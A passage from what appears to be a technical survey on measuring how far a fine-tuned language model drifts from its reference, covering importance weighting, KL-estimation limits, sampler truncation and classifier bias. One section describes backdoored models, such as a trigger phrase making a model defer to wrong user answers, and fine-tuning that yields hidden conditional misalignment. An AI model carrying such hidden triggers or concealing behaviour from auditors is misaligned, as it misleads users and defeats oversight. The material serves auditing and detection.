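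$$e^{-t/4} + 2\sqrt{P_{\text{ft}}\big(\log r > \mathrm{KL} + t/2\big)}.$$

With $n = e^{\mathrm{KL}-t}$, the average ratio is very probably well below 1 once $t$ is large compared with the spread of the log-ratios. These bounds are too loose for planning a study. The term $e^{-t/4}$ alone doesn't fall to 0.1 until $t$ reaches 9.2, which requires 10,000 times $e^{\mathrm{KL}}$ responses.

A coin-flip example from Chatterjee and Diaconis also applies to text. Suppose every response has 100 tokens and each token is either A or B. The reference model picks A half the time and the fine-tuned model picks it 70 percent of the time, independently at each position. The reverse KL is 8.2 nats, so the threshold is about 3,700 responses. The average of $r^2$ is $1.16^{100}$, or 2.8 million, so an evaluator who chose the sample size from the variance would collect about 750 times as many responses. But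 the log-ratios have a standard deviation of 3.9 nats, so even the 3,700 figure is accurate only to within a factor of about 50 in either direction.

Whether to base the sample size on the KL or the chi-squared divergence depends on how much rare, very large errors matter. *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) derives necessary and sufficient sample sizes from the chi-squared divergence plus one. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) covers the case where the chi-squared divergence is infinite but the KL divergence is finite. The mean squared error is then infinite at every sample size, although the typical absolute error may be moderate.

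Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026) showed in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* that, as the problem gets harder, the estimate converges exactly when the sample size becomes much larger than the density ratio of almost every response the fine-tuned model writes. A few huge log-ratios can therefore raise the KL without making importance weighting harder. Suppose 1 percent of the fine-tuned model's responses have a log-ratio of 1,000 and the rest are almost unchanged. The KL is about 10 nats, but a modest sample of reference responses still estimates the rate of any behavior to within about one percentage point. The sample misses the 1 percent, though, and those may be the responses a safety evaluator is looking for.

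For a rare behavior, the condition applies to the ratio divided by the behavior's rate in the fine-tuned model. Suppose, as in the earlier case, that compliance with a harmful request rises from 0.1 to 2 percent, and that every compliant response becomes 20 times as likely. The ratio divided by the rate is then 20/0.02 = 1,000, so the evaluator needs at least several thousand reference responses. For responses sampled directly from the fine-tuned model, the corresponding number is 1/0.02 = 50, so importance weighting needs 20 times as many responses as direct sampling. If fine-tuning had instead lowered compliance from 2 to 0.1 percent, the two numbers would swap and importance weighting would need fewer responses.

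### Why the sample cannot vouch for itself

A common way to check an importance-weighted estimate is to compute its variance from the same sample. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that this check will very probably pass by a sample size that depends only on the chosen tolerance, not on how far apart the two distributions are. Until the sample includes a large ratio, all its ratios are close to zero and hardly vary. In the example with 100 tokens, the estimated standard deviation stayed fairly small at sample sizes from one to a million, including those where the estimate was badly wrong.

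They suggest checking instead what share of the total weight comes from the largest ratio, averaged over repeated samples. If that share is below, say, 1 percent, the sample is probably large enough. This check caught the failure in the coin-flip example, but they also construct a case where it fails. The reference model gives $N$ responses equal probability, and the target distribution puts slightly more than half its probability on one of them. Until that response is sampled, every ratio is 1/2, so no ratio dominates the total.

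Fine-tuning could plausibly produce a case like this, for example by training a model to give a stock answer. An evaluator who knows the exact ratios gets a warning, because they average 0.5 instead of 1. If the stock answer makes up only 1 percent of the fine-tuned model's responses, the warning is much weaker, because the ratios average 0.99 and sampling noise could easily explain the difference from 1.

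### How the variance grows with length

A response's ratio is the product of its token ratios. If the token ratios are independent under the reference model, the average of the squared product equals the product of the averages of the squares. Chen and colleagues write this as

$$1+\chi^2_T = (1+\chi^2_1)^T,$$

where $\chi^2_1$ is the chi-squared divergence for one token and $\chi^2_T$ the divergence for $T$ tokens. If the squared ratio averages 1.01 per token, a 1,000-token response has an average of $1.01^{1000}$, or about 21,000.

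The log-ratio grows far more slowly because its mean and variance add over tokens instead of multiplying. The table compares the ratio and the log-ratio, assuming that tokens are independent and that the change at each token is small. Under these assumptions, the log-ratio of a whole response is roughly normal.

| Tokens | Average of $r^2$ | Reverse KL (nats) | Responses needed to estimate KL to ±0.1 nats | Responses needed for the average ratio to be within ±0.1 |
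|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.7 | 0.5 | 100 | 170 |
| 500 | 145 | 2.5 | 500 | 14,000 |
| 1,000 | 21,000 | 5.0 | 1,000 | 2.1 million |
| 2,000 | 440 million | 10.0 | 2,000 | 44 billion |

The "±" means one standard error. The last column is calculated from the variance, so by Chatterjee and Diaconis's argument it overstates how many responses a typically accurate estimate needs. But their threshold of $e^{\mathrm{KL}}$ also grows exponentially, from about 150 responses at 1,000 tokens to 21,000 at 2,000 tokens.

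Tokens in real text are not independent, so a calculation that assumes they are can make the average of $r^2$ too high or too low. In the earlier example, where fine-tuning changes only how often a response opens with "Certainly", the average of $r^2$ is 2.0 at every length. Now suppose that half of all responses are on a topic that fine-tuning did not affect, and that the squared ratio averages 1.02 per token on the other half. The overall average per token is still 1.01, but over 1,000 tokens the average of $r^2$ is about 200 million, nearly 10,000 times what the independent calculation gives.

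The average squared ratio for a whole response can grow exponentially with length even when the tokens are not independent. If the squared ratio of the next token averages at least 1.01 after every possible prefix, each additional token multiplies the average for the whole response by at least 1.01. Growth therefore depends on whether the fine-tuned model keeps differing from the reference as the response goes on. Chen and colleagues note that for Markov chains, where the next state depends only on the current one, a property of the transition rule called its spectral radius sets the rate of growth. No comparably simple formula is available for a language model, because its next token can depend on the entire text so far.

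Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured the size of these log-ratios in practice in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*. Their model answers a problem, receives a written critique and tries again. They compared the model's probability for a response with and without the first attempt and critique in its prompt, using the 30 competition mathematics problems in AIME24. The log-ratio averaged 142 nats per response and 0.13 nats per token, with a standard deviation of 0.55 nats per token.

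Only the prompt changes here, and the parameters stay the same, so this is not drift from fine-tuning. Song and colleagues also do not state the direction of the ratio. The measurement still gives a sense of scale. The two averages imply responses of around 1,100 tokens, and if 142 nats is the relevant KL, importance weighting would need more than $10^{61}$ responses. Averaging the log-ratios would need far fewer. If the tokens were independent, the log-ratio of a whole response would have a standard deviation of about 18 nats, and 100 responses would give the average to within about 2 nats.

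### What samples alone can certify

When the density ratio is unknown, an evaluator may still want a guaranteed lower bound on the KL divergence. McAllester and Stratos prove that any such bound must be small unless the sample is very large. Suppose the evaluator knows a distribution $P$ completely but has only $N \ge 2$ independent samples from another distribution $Q$, and uses them to compute a number $B$. Suppose also that the method is distribution-free, meaning that for every possible $P$ and $Q$, $B$ is at most $\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. Then, whatever $Q$ is, $B$ is at most $\ln N$ with probability at least $1-4\delta$.

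With a million samples, the method can therefore certify at most about 13.8 nats, and with a billion, about 20.7. If the guarantee has 99 percent confidence, the certified value stays below this limit at least 96 percent of the time. Certifying 142 nats would again take more than $10^{61}$ samples.

The proof builds a decoy that is hard to tell from $Q$:

$$\tilde Q = \Big(1-\frac1N\Big)Q + \frac1N P.$$

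1. The decoy gives every response at least $1/N$ times the probability that $P$ gives it. The ratio of $P$ to $\tilde Q$ is therefore never more than $N$, and $\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,\tilde Q)$ is at most $\ln N$.
2. Sampling from the decoy amounts to drawing from $Q$ almost every time and from $P$ once in $N$ draws on average. The chance that all $N$ draws come from $Q$ is $(1-1/N)^N$, which is at least 1/4.
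3. When that happens, the sample looks exactly like a sample from $Q$. If the method returned more than $\ln N$ on samples from $Q$ with probability above $4\delta$, it would do so on samples from the decoy with probability above $\delta$. That would break its guarantee, because the decoy's KL is at most $\ln N$.

*Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (Ozair, Lynch and colleagues, 2019) restates the limit for an evaluator who has only samples from both distributions, such as someone with text-only access to both models. In this case, the limit applies to both forward and reverse KL. It does not prevent the evaluator from detecting a change, since any certified value above zero is enough.

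The theorem doesn't apply when both models' probabilities are known. The decoy works only because the evaluator can't look up the probability $Q$ assigns to typical responses from $P$. An evaluator with both sets of probabilities would immediately see the difference between $Q$ and the decoy, and could average the known log-ratios.

The middle case, in which an auditor can run the reference model but only sample the fine-tuned one, depends on the direction of the KL. For forward KL, the reference is the known $P$ and the fine-tuned model is the sampled $Q$, so the ceiling applies. Reverse KL escapes it. For any language model $m$ whose probabilities the auditor can compute,

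$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ft}}\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) \ge \mathbb{E}_{\text{ft}}\left[\log\frac{m}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\right].$$

The auditor can train $m$ to imitate the fine-tuned model and then average these log-ratios over held-out responses. If 1 percent of the reference model is mixed into $m$, no log-ratio is below −4.6. Capping the log-ratios at 50 can only lower the average, so the bound remains valid. With 10,000 responses, the statistical error is then about 0.7 nats at 95 percent confidence. With a good enough imitation, the auditor could certify a KL of over 40 nats, compared with $\ln 10{,}000 \approx 9.2$.

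### Why learned bounds become unstable

The Donsker–Varadhan formula from the previous section has the same form as this inequality, but its score does not come with a normalized distribution, so the evaluator has to estimate the normalizing term, $\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[e^T]$. This term is an average of ratios and needs exponentially many samples. Song and Ermon show that the problem persists even if training has found the exact log-ratio. For a closely related bound that subtracts the average ratio without taking its logarithm, the variance is at least $(e^{\mathrm{KL}}-1)/n$ at every sample size. The same minimum applies to Donsker–Varadhan as $n$ becomes large.

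With a KL of 10 nats and 10,000 reference responses, the related bound has a standard deviation of at least 1.5 nats. At 20 nats the minimum is 220 nats, which makes the estimate useless. The variance comes from estimating a term that equals exactly 1 when the ratio is correct. An evaluator who knew the ratio was correct could drop this term and average the log-ratios, but with a learned ratio the term is needed to keep the result from overstating the KL.

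Belghazi and colleagues introduced a neural-network version of the Donsker–Varadhan estimator and claimed that it needs only polynomially many samples. McAllester and Stratos later found a mistake in the proof, which applied a standard inequality for averages using the range of the score, even though the quantity being averaged was the exponential of the score. With the correct range, the required number of samples is exponential.

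Other estimators avoid the high variance by accepting bias. Contrastive predictive coding picks the true match for an item out of $n$ candidates, and its estimate of mutual information cannot exceed $\ln n$. *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* finds that existing bounds of this family have either high bias or high variance when the true mutual information is large. Mutual information is the KL between the joint distribution of two variables and the distribution they would have if they were independent, so these results concern KL estimation generally.

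Song and Ermon also propose a test that does not require the true value. Two independent copies of a problem should have twice the KL of one. They tried this on images by estimating how much information the top rows give about the whole image, first for one image and then for two unrelated ones. When many rows were visible, the estimators that learn a ratio directly gave about the same value for two images as for one. An evaluator could run the same test on drift by pairing independent responses and checking whether the estimated KL doubles.

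### What assumptions can buy

The ceiling of $\ln N$ applies to methods that work for every pair of distributions, so assumptions about the models can raise it. In the earlier example, the models write only A and B, with 1,000 tokens per response. If the evaluator knows that each model draws every token independently with the same probabilities, 100 responses per model provide 100,000 tokens from each, enough to estimate both rates of A very precisely. The KL estimate is then 82 nats, with a standard error of about 2, far above the general ceiling of $\ln 100 \approx 4.6$. The assumption rules out the decoy, because no model with independent tokens writes an entire response in another model's style once in 100 tries.

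For less artificial data, McAllester and Stratos fit separate probability models and subtract their average log losses. In a simulation with a true value of 106.3 nats, this gave 104.2, even when the fitted distributions had the wrong shape. The Donsker–Varadhan estimate was 62.0, and contrastive predictive coding gave 4.85, the logarithm of its batch size of 128. They tuned every method using the true value, so these are best-case results. They also estimated 120 bits (83 nats) of mutual information between related news articles and −2.4 bits between randomly paired articles, where the true value should be about zero. The method guarantees neither a lower nor an upper bound, because errors in the two fitted models can make the difference too high or too low.

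The decoy is harder to rule out for fine-tuned language models than for the A-and-B models. A reference model trained on varied text may occasionally write a complete response in the style that fine-tuning later makes standard. If it does so once in a million responses, and fine-tuning changes only how often this happens, the reverse KL is at most 13.8 nats, however long the responses are. Most of this comes from the first few tokens, because once the style is established, both models continue in nearly the same way. An evaluator who measured the log-ratio on those first tokens and extrapolated the per-token rate to the whole response could report a drift of hundreds of nats.

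## Theory on text that one model produces and the other does not

In the previous section, every density ratio existed, but the largest ones rarely appeared in a sample. If the reference model gives a response zero probability, the ratio does not exist. An evaluator can also miss ratios that do exist because neither model was given the prompts they belong to. Sampling more responses to the same prompts does not solve either problem.

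### Rare responses and impossible ones

A distribution's support is the set of outcomes to which it gives positive probability. Chen and colleagues distinguish three levels of weak support. The first is support mismatch, where the fine-tuned model produces some responses that the reference model cannot. The second is thin overlap, where every ratio exists but some are very large. The third is singularity, which for text means that the two models have no responses in common.

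Chen and colleagues define thin overlap as a density ratio with no upper limit. Strictly, language models with a maximum response length can't meet this definition, because they have finitely many possible responses. But if the reference model gives every token a probability of at least one in a million, the ratio for a 500-token response can still reach $10^{3000}$, so the practical problem is the same.

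Thin overlap and support mismatch look the same in a small sample but differ in a large one. In the earlier example where response C rises from 1 to 30 percent, the average ratio is about 0.7 until C appears among the reference responses, and it approaches 1 as the sample grows. If the reference model's probability for C is exactly zero, the average stays at 0.7 however many responses the evaluator collects, because the reference model never produces a response that makes up 30 percent of the fine-tuned model's output.

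Chen and colleagues report that evaluators often mistake support mismatch for thin overlap with a large variance. Capping the largest ratios can make the estimate steadier, but the estimate still leaves out C. Evaluators who make the opposite mistake, treating thin overlap as support mismatch, report a wider range than the data require.

If the reference model writes text that the fine-tuned model never writes, the ratio is 0, which makes forward KL infinite but leaves reverse KL unaffected.

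### What one impossible token does to a response

Since token probabilities multiply, a single zero makes the probability of the whole response zero. Suppose the fine-tuned model gives the three tokens of a response probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9, and the reference model gives them 0.5, 0 and 0.9. Two of the three probabilities are the same in both models, but the ratio for the response is 0.09 divided by 0. The log ratio is a sum with one term per token, and the second token's term is infinite, so no finite term can offset it.

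Longer responses are more likely to contain a token to which the reference model assigns zero probability, which leaves the density ratio undefined. If the fine-tuned model picks such a token 1 percent of the time, after any prefix, then only $0.99^{500}$, or about 0.7 percent, of its 500-token responses have a defined ratio.

Chen and colleagues make the stronger claim that one such gap makes the two distributions mutually singular, but they show only that the ratio doesn't exist for some responses. Both models can still write the remaining 0.7 percent.

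Impossible tokens make a change easier to detect, because a single response that the reference model could not have written proves that something differs, provided that the auditor knows the reference model's exact settings. If 30 percent of the fine-tuned model's responses contain such a token, a sample of ten responses will include at least one of them 97 percent of the time. But these responses also make the reverse KL infinite, so it cannot measure the size of the change.

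### How sampling settings create zeros

Language models normally compute token probabilities with a softmax, which converts each token's score $z_v$ into

$$\frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}.$$

The softmax gives every token some probability because an exponential is always positive, as Martins, Marinho and Martins (2020) point out in *Sparse Text Generation*. Two softmax models with the same vocabulary therefore have a density ratio for every response. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (2022) explains that training also favors giving unexpected words some probability, because the loss approaches infinity as the probability of a word that does occur approaches zero.

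The zeros come from the sampler, the software that draws tokens from these probabilities. *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees* (2026) defines the usual rules for choosing which tokens to keep. Top-k sampling keeps the $k$ most probable tokens, top-p keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose total probability reaches $p$, and min-p keeps tokens whose probability is at least a fixed fraction of the top token's. The sampler then sets every other token's probability to zero and rescales the kept tokens' probabilities to add up to 1. Such settings are common, and NVIDIA, for instance, recommends a top-p of 0.95 for running one DeepSeek model locally.

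The table applies truncation to the mild three-response example, treating A, B and C as a vocabulary of three tokens.

| Sampler | Reference (A, B, C) | Fine-tuned (A, B, C) | Reverse KL | Forward KL | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full vocabulary | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.5, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.157 | 0.121 | 0.20 |
| Top-p of 0.85 | 0.667, 0.333, 0 | 0.5, 0.2, 0.3 | infinite | 0.362 | 0.30 |
| Top-k of 2 | 0.667, 0.333, 0 | 0.625, 0, 0.375 | infinite | infinite | 0.375 |
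| Top-k of 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a top-p of 0.85, the sampler drops C from the reference model because A and B have a combined probability of 0.9. It keeps all three tokens for the fine-tuned model, whose top two reach only 0.8. Reverse KL becomes infinite because C now has a probability of 30 percent under the fine-tuned model and zero under the reference model. *Generation Order and Parallel Decoding in Masked Diffusion Models* (2026) proves in general that one such outcome is enough. With a top-k of 1, both models always choose A, so the change disappears from the text even though the parameters are the same in every row.

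A system can produce good text even when its KL divergence is infinite. *On the Usefulness of Embeddings, Clusters and Strings for Text Generator Evaluation* (2022) notes that top-k and top-p sampling usually improve a system's writing but give it an infinitely bad score on KL-based measures.

Truncated sampling can also look like drift between identical models. *A Mathematical Theory of Top-k Sparse Attention via Total Variation Distance* (2025) compares a softmax distribution with its own truncated version. The KL from full to truncated is infinite, but the KL from truncated to full is the negative log of the kept tokens' total probability, because truncation divides each kept token's probability by that total. Wang, Steeves and Liu (2026), in *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR*, measured an average total of 0.99 in a small model that sampled with a top-k of 20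 and a top-p of 0.95. That gives an average KL of at least $-\ln 0.99$, or about 0.01 nats per token. Over 500 tokens, an auditor who compared truncated text with full-vocabulary probabilities would find about 5 nats of drift, even though the models were identical.

Stored log-probabilities can hide the mismatch. Wang, Steeves and Liu point out that vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, returns log-probabilities from before truncation by default. With the top-k of 2 in the table, the fine-tuned model's samples are 62.5 percent A and 37.5 percent C. Averaging the full-vocabulary log-ratios over these samples gives 0.298 nats, whereas the full-vocabulary KL is 0.157 nats and the KL between the truncated distributions is infinite.

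An evaluator who controls the sampler can switch truncation off, as *Stale but Stable* (2026) does in its training experiments. The paper also describes recording the tokens that the sampler kept and rescaling the other model's probabilities over the same set. In the top-k example, the reference model's probabilities for A and C become 0.857 and 0.143, and reverse KL becomes a finite 0.16 nats. But this calculation ignores B, which fine-tuning removed from the sampled text. An auditor who receives truncated text through an API usually can't use either method, and can measure only how the deployed system behaves at its current settings.

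### Prompts that nobody tried

A drift estimate covers only the prompts in its set. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, gives an example of why this matters. Khilar trained small models to answer questions correctly even if the user suggested a wrong answer, but to agree with the user when the prompt began with "Quartz ledger:". A successful backdoor of this kind leaves accuracy on ordinary prompts unchanged, at about 88 percent, and makes the model follow the user's wrong suggestion almost every time the phrase appears.

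If fine-tuning changed the model's behavior only on prompts containing the trigger, the ratio would be 1 on every other prompt, and even perfect estimates on a million of those prompts would give a measured drift of zero. Guessing the trigger is infeasible, because Khilar's main model has a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens and splits the trigger into four tokens, so there are about $6 \times 10^{18}$ candidates. Sampling real user traffic helps only if people use the trigger. If it appears in one prompt in 100,000, a random sample of 10,000 prompts has about a 90 percent chance of missing it.

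Changes that depend on the prompt can also arise without an attacker. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure computer code and harmless chat. On standard test questions, fewer than 0.4 percent of answers were misaligned, even when 90 percent of the training data was insecure code. When an added instruction asked for the answer as a Python string, the rate was 25 percent for the model trained on 90 percent insecure code and 22.3 percent for the model trained on 20 percent.

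Dubiński and colleagues counted misaligned answers and did not compute density ratios, so token probabilities on the standard questions may well have shifted without producing a bad answer. Logit comparisons by Kocher and colleagues suggest that such shifts are common, since fine-tuning left traces in the logits even on unrelated web text. For models whose behavior depended heavily on context, such as the language of the request, a multilingual collection could reveal behaviors that ordinary web text had not. These logit traces hint at what fine-tuning taught, but they don't give the density ratio on the prompts where the behavior appears.

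In the worst case, testing may not reveal that a model has been changed. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone can alter a classifier so that nobody without a secret key can feasibly find even one input on which the original and altered versions differ, however often they query both. The construction is for classifiers, and a backdoor installed by ordinary fine-tuning may be much easier to find.

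An auditor who has the models' parameters can also look for evidence of a backdoor in the weights. Khilar compared each fine-tuned model's weights with the original's, without running the fine-tuned model, and recovered a token of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors, across two model families. The method failed on all eight models that Khilar had trained to evade it.

### What an estimator returns where it has no data

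A learned density ratio estimator gives an estimate for any input, including inputs unlike anything in its training data. Chen and colleagues call estimates for these unfamiliar inputs extrapolation, because they come from the form of the estimator and not from observations.

For a response whose features lie far from every sample, two estimators could both fit the samples well and still give very different density ratios. Least-squares importance fitting uses Gaussian kernels, which fall toward zero away from the samples. Five kernel widths from its center, a kernel has dropped to about 0.000004 of its height, so the estimated ratio is close to 0. A logistic regression whose log-odds rise by 2 per unit of distance would instead give a ratio of about 22,000 after five units. The available samples provide no evidence about which estimate is closer to the truth.

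Density ratio estimates are also poorly determined in regions where only one model has samples. Suppose a certain word appears in many of the fine-tuned model's responses and in none of the reference model's. A classifier can always lower its loss on those responses by raising the odds it assigns to the fine-tuned model. Odds of 148 give a loss of 0.0067 per response, odds of 22,000 give 0.000045, and odds of 485 million give practically zero. These losses differ so little that the estimated ratio depends mostly on when training stopped and how strongly it penalized large weights. The true ratio may be undefined, or it may be moderate and the reference sample too small to include the word.

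Held-out data do not expose the problem if they come from the same prompts and the same samplers, because they have the same gaps.

### Restricting the claim

The simplest remedy is to limit the claim to the prompts and responses that the data cover. This requires no new assumption, but the result can be misleading unless the evaluator also states how much was left out. In the top-p row of the table, the fine-tuned model writes A or B 70 percent of the time. Among those responses, the split is 71 to 29, compared with 67 to 33 for the reference model, and the reverse KL is only 0.005 nats. That figure alone would suggest almost no drift, even though 30 percent of the fine-tuned model's responses are ones the reference model cannot produce.

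The equivalent for prompts is a statement such as "no measurable change on these 5,000 customer-service questions". This is weaker than "the model has not changed", which a safety evaluator may need to establish.

### Reporting bounds

*Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* (Khan, Saveski and Ugander, 2023) uses records of an old decision rule to estimate how a new one would perform. Importance weights are infinite where the old rule never took an action that the new one would take. The paper therefore estimates the part of the new rule's performance that the records identify and bounds the rest.

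Suppose an evaluator has labeled the reference model's responses and wants to know the fine-tuned model's refusal rate. In the top-p example, A is a refusal and B is not, while C never appeared among the reference responses and so has no label. A contributes 50 percentage points and C contributes between 0 and 30, so the refusal rate lies between 50 and 80 percent. Labeling more reference responses would make the estimate of A's contribution more precise but would not narrow the 30-point range.

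If a drift measure has a maximum, we can also bound its average over all prompts when some kinds of prompts are untested. Suppose total variation averages 0.02 on the kinds of prompts that make up 99 percent of use, and the rest are untested. Total variation is always between 0 and 1, so the overall average is between 0.0198 and 0.0298. KL has no general maximum, so if it averages 0.05 nats on the tested prompts, the overall average is at least 0.0495 nats but could be arbitrarily large.

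Khan and colleagues narrow their bounds by assuming smoothness. If two cases are a distance $d$ apart, their average outcomes may differ by at most $L \times d$, where the analyst chooses $L$. For example, if $L$ is 1 and a model refuses a tested prompt 90 percent of the time, it would refuse an untested prompt at distance 0.2 at least 70 percent of the time. Repeating the calculation with several values of $L$ shows how much the conclusion depends on the assumption.

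The smoothness assumption is poorly suited to backdoors. Adding the trigger "Quartz ledger:" barely changes a question, but it changes the answer almost every time. To allow for that, $L$ has to be so large that the bounds are as wide as they were without the assumption. Smoothness is more plausible for ordinary variation in wording, where an evaluator could support the assumption by testing paraphrases.

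Chen and colleagues list bounds for whole sequences as an open problem. Multiplying single-step bounds does not give valid sharp bounds for the sequence, because a gap at one step affects which continuations remain identifiable.

### Smoothing

A third option is to remove the zero probabilities. Martins and colleagues add a small number $\varepsilon$ to every token's probability and rescale, so the logarithm is always finite. They acknowledge that this scores a modified distribution instead of the original.

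The choice of $\varepsilon$ can determine how much drift an evaluator measures. If the evaluator smooths the truncated reference model in the top-p example, reverse KL is 0.79 nats with $\varepsilon = 0.01$, 2.16 with $\varepsilon = 0.0001$ and 3.54 with $\varepsilon = 0.000001$. Each hundredfold reduction adds about 1.38 nats, so the estimate grows without limit. Chen and colleagues suggest checking whether an estimated ratio is stable as the amount of smoothing changes, and the ratio in this example fails that check. They also report that there is no established theory for choosing the amount from data.

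Mixing the two models avoids the arbitrary constant. Martins and colleagues use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages the KL divergences from each distribution to their equal mixture. The result is always finite because the mixture gives positive probability to everything that either model can write. It never exceeds $\ln 2$, or 0.693 nats, and in the top-p example it is 0.118 nats. The relative density ratio also uses a mixture, and both measures make large changes hard to distinguish. For example, the Jensen–Shannon divergence reaches its maximum for a fine-tuned model that has nothing in common with its reference, but also for one that only adds a new opening word to every response, if the reference model can never open with that word.

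## Simulations with known answers: bias in high dimensions

An evaluator who estimates a density ratio from text usually has no true value to check it against. Researchers therefore test estimators on synthetic data, mostly from Gaussian distributions, where the ratio at every point and the KL can be calculated exactly. In these tests, an ordinary classifier measures small differences well but usually understates large ones, sometimes by a factor of ten. Newer methods remove much of this error, but nearly all the evidence for them comes from distributions far simpler than text.

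### The density chasm

Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann (2020), in *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation*, named this failure the density chasm and demonstrated it in one dimension with two Gaussians centered on zero, one a million times narrower than the other. The KL divergence from the narrow one to the broad one is 13.3 nats. Their classifier had exactly the right form and a single unknown parameter, which set how sharply the ratio falls away from its peak. They found the best value by grid search, so neither a wrong model nor a failed optimization could explain a bad result. With 10,000 samples from each distribution, the value with the lowest loss was still far from the true value. Across the sample sizes they tried, exponentially more samples reduced the error only linearly.

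The error comes from a gap in the data. The closest of the 10,000 broad samples typically lies about 90 narrow standard deviations from the center. Any ratio that drops to nearly zero somewhere inside that gap separates the two samples almost perfectly, so the loss is almost flat over a wide range of parameter values. The slight remaining slope pushes the fit toward too gentle a drop, because a higher ratio slightly lowers the loss on the narrow samples and no broad sample is close enough to raise it. The fitted peak is typically about ten times too wide. Ten times as many samples would shrink both the gap and the fitted width about tenfold. Since the unknown parameter is a logarithm, each tenfold increase in data reduces the error by the same amount.

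The KL estimate would be nearly right in this example, at about 13.8 nats, but only because Rhodes and colleagues fixed the height of the peak at its true value. A classifier normally has to learn the height too, and then the estimate tends to be too low, because raising log-odds that are already high barely lowers the loss.

Rhodes and colleagues found that a single classifier typically works when the KL divergence is below about 20 nats and is often severely inaccurate above that. This threshold is a rule of thumb, and their own one-dimensional example fails at 13.3 nats because 10,000 samples are too few for a ratio that large.

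### What the error bounds say

Kitazawa (2024), in *Bounds on L_p Errors in Density Ratio Estimation via f-Divergence Loss Functions*, separates the effect of dimension from the effect of KL. The $L_p$ error of an estimated ratio is

$$\big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\,|\hat r - r|^p\big)^{1/p}.$$

With $p=1$ this is the average absolute error, and with $p=2$ the root mean squared error. Higher values of $p$ give more weight to the largest errors. For data in $d$ dimensions and $N$ samples from each distribution, Kitazawa's lower bound on the expected error is, for large $N$,

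$$\frac{1}{N^{1/d}}\left(\frac{1}{L}\,e^{\frac{p-1}{p}\mathrm{KL}\,-\,1} - K\,\mathrm{diam}\right).$$

Here KL is the reverse KL, $L$ limits how fast the true log-ratio can change from point to point, $K$ does the same for the estimated ratio, and diam is the width of the region that contains the data. A matching upper bound shrinks like $N^{-1/d}$. Both bounds hold for a family of loss functions if training stops when the loss on held-out data stops improving.

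The factor $N^{-1/d}$ means that halving the error takes $2^d$ times as many samples, which is 32 times as many in 5 dimensions and about $10^{15}$ times as many in 50. The exponential disappears for $p=1$, but if the KL rises from 2 to 12 nats, it grows by a factor of about 150 for $p=2$ and nearly 800 for $p=3$. The mild behavior at $p=1$ makes sense, because an estimated ratio that averages 1, as a true ratio does, cannot have an average absolute error above 2.

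The lower bound assumes that the log-ratio differs between any two points by at least a fixed fraction of their distance. This cannot hold exactly in three or more dimensions, where a continuous log-ratio takes the same value at many separate points. The exponential growth is therefore better read as a prediction, and Kitazawa's experiments agree with it. On 5-dimensional data with KLs from 1 to 14 nats, the $L_2$ and $L_3$ errors rose steeply with KL, with $L_3$ rising faster, while the $L_1$ error rose only mildly. In a second experiment, with the KL fixed at 3 nats, all three errors rose as the number of dimensions increased from 50 to 100 to 200.

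These are errors in the ratio itself, which matter most for importance weighting and chi-squared. KL depends only on the average log-ratio and is easier to estimate under stronger assumptions. *Neural Estimation of Statistical Divergences* (Sreekumar and Goldfeld, 2021) studies networks with one hidden layer of $k$ neurons, trained on $n$ samples from each distribution. If the data lie in a bounded region and the log-ratio is smooth enough, the error of the KL estimate shrinks at least as fast as $k^{-1/2} + n^{-1/2}$. Halving this bound takes four times as many neurons and samples, whatever the dimension.

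The same rate holds for chi-squared but not for total variation, where the rate still depends on the dimension. The best discriminator for total variation jumps from −1 to 1 wherever one distribution's probability overtakes the other's, which is hard for a network to approximate. Even for KL, the rate describes only how quickly the error shrinks. The error can still start out very large when the log-ratio is large, because the estimator has to average the log-ratio's exponential.

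### Restraining the classifier

Flexible classifiers can also overestimate KL divergence. In *Reliable Estimation of KL Divergence using a Discriminator*, Ghimire, Masoomi and Dy (2021) trained a neural network on 5,000 samples from each of two Gaussians in two dimensions and repeated the experiment 30 times. When the true KL was 38.3 nats, the error was 60.6 nats, with a standard deviation between runs of about 59. An underestimate can't be off by more than 38.3 nats unless it is negative, so at least some runs must have produced large overestimates.

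They then restricted the network to a family of smooth functions and added a complexity penalty to the loss. The improvement was large at all three KL divergences they tested.

| True KL (nats) | Error, ordinary network | Error, penalized network | Variance, ordinary network | Variance, penalized network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.2 | 0.002 |
| 13.8 | 5.8 | 1.07 | 223 | 4.4 |
| 38.3 | 60.6 | 9.7 | 3,521 | 33 |

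The last error is still a quarter of the true value, even in only two dimensions. The evaluator also has to choose the strength of the penalty. As Ghimire and colleagues increased it, the variance kept falling, but the bias first fell and then rose. An evaluator can measure the variance by retraining the classifier several times, but can't measure the bias without knowing the true KL, so stable estimates alone don't show that the penalty is right.

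### Telescoping through intermediate distributions

Rhodes and colleagues reasoned that a classifier learns too little because its task is too easy, so their method, telescoping, replaces one easy task with several harder ones. It has three steps.

1. Build a chain of intermediate data sets, called waymarks, between the two samples. For continuous data, each waymark point is a weighted sum of one point from each distribution, and the weights shift gradually along the chain.
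2. Train a classifier on each pair of neighbors.
3. Evaluate all the classifiers at the same point and add up their log-odds.

The sum gives the full log-ratio because the intermediate densities cancel:

$$\log\frac{p_0(x)}{p_m(x)} = \sum_{k=0}^{m-1}\log\frac{p_k(x)}{p_{k+1}(x)}.$$

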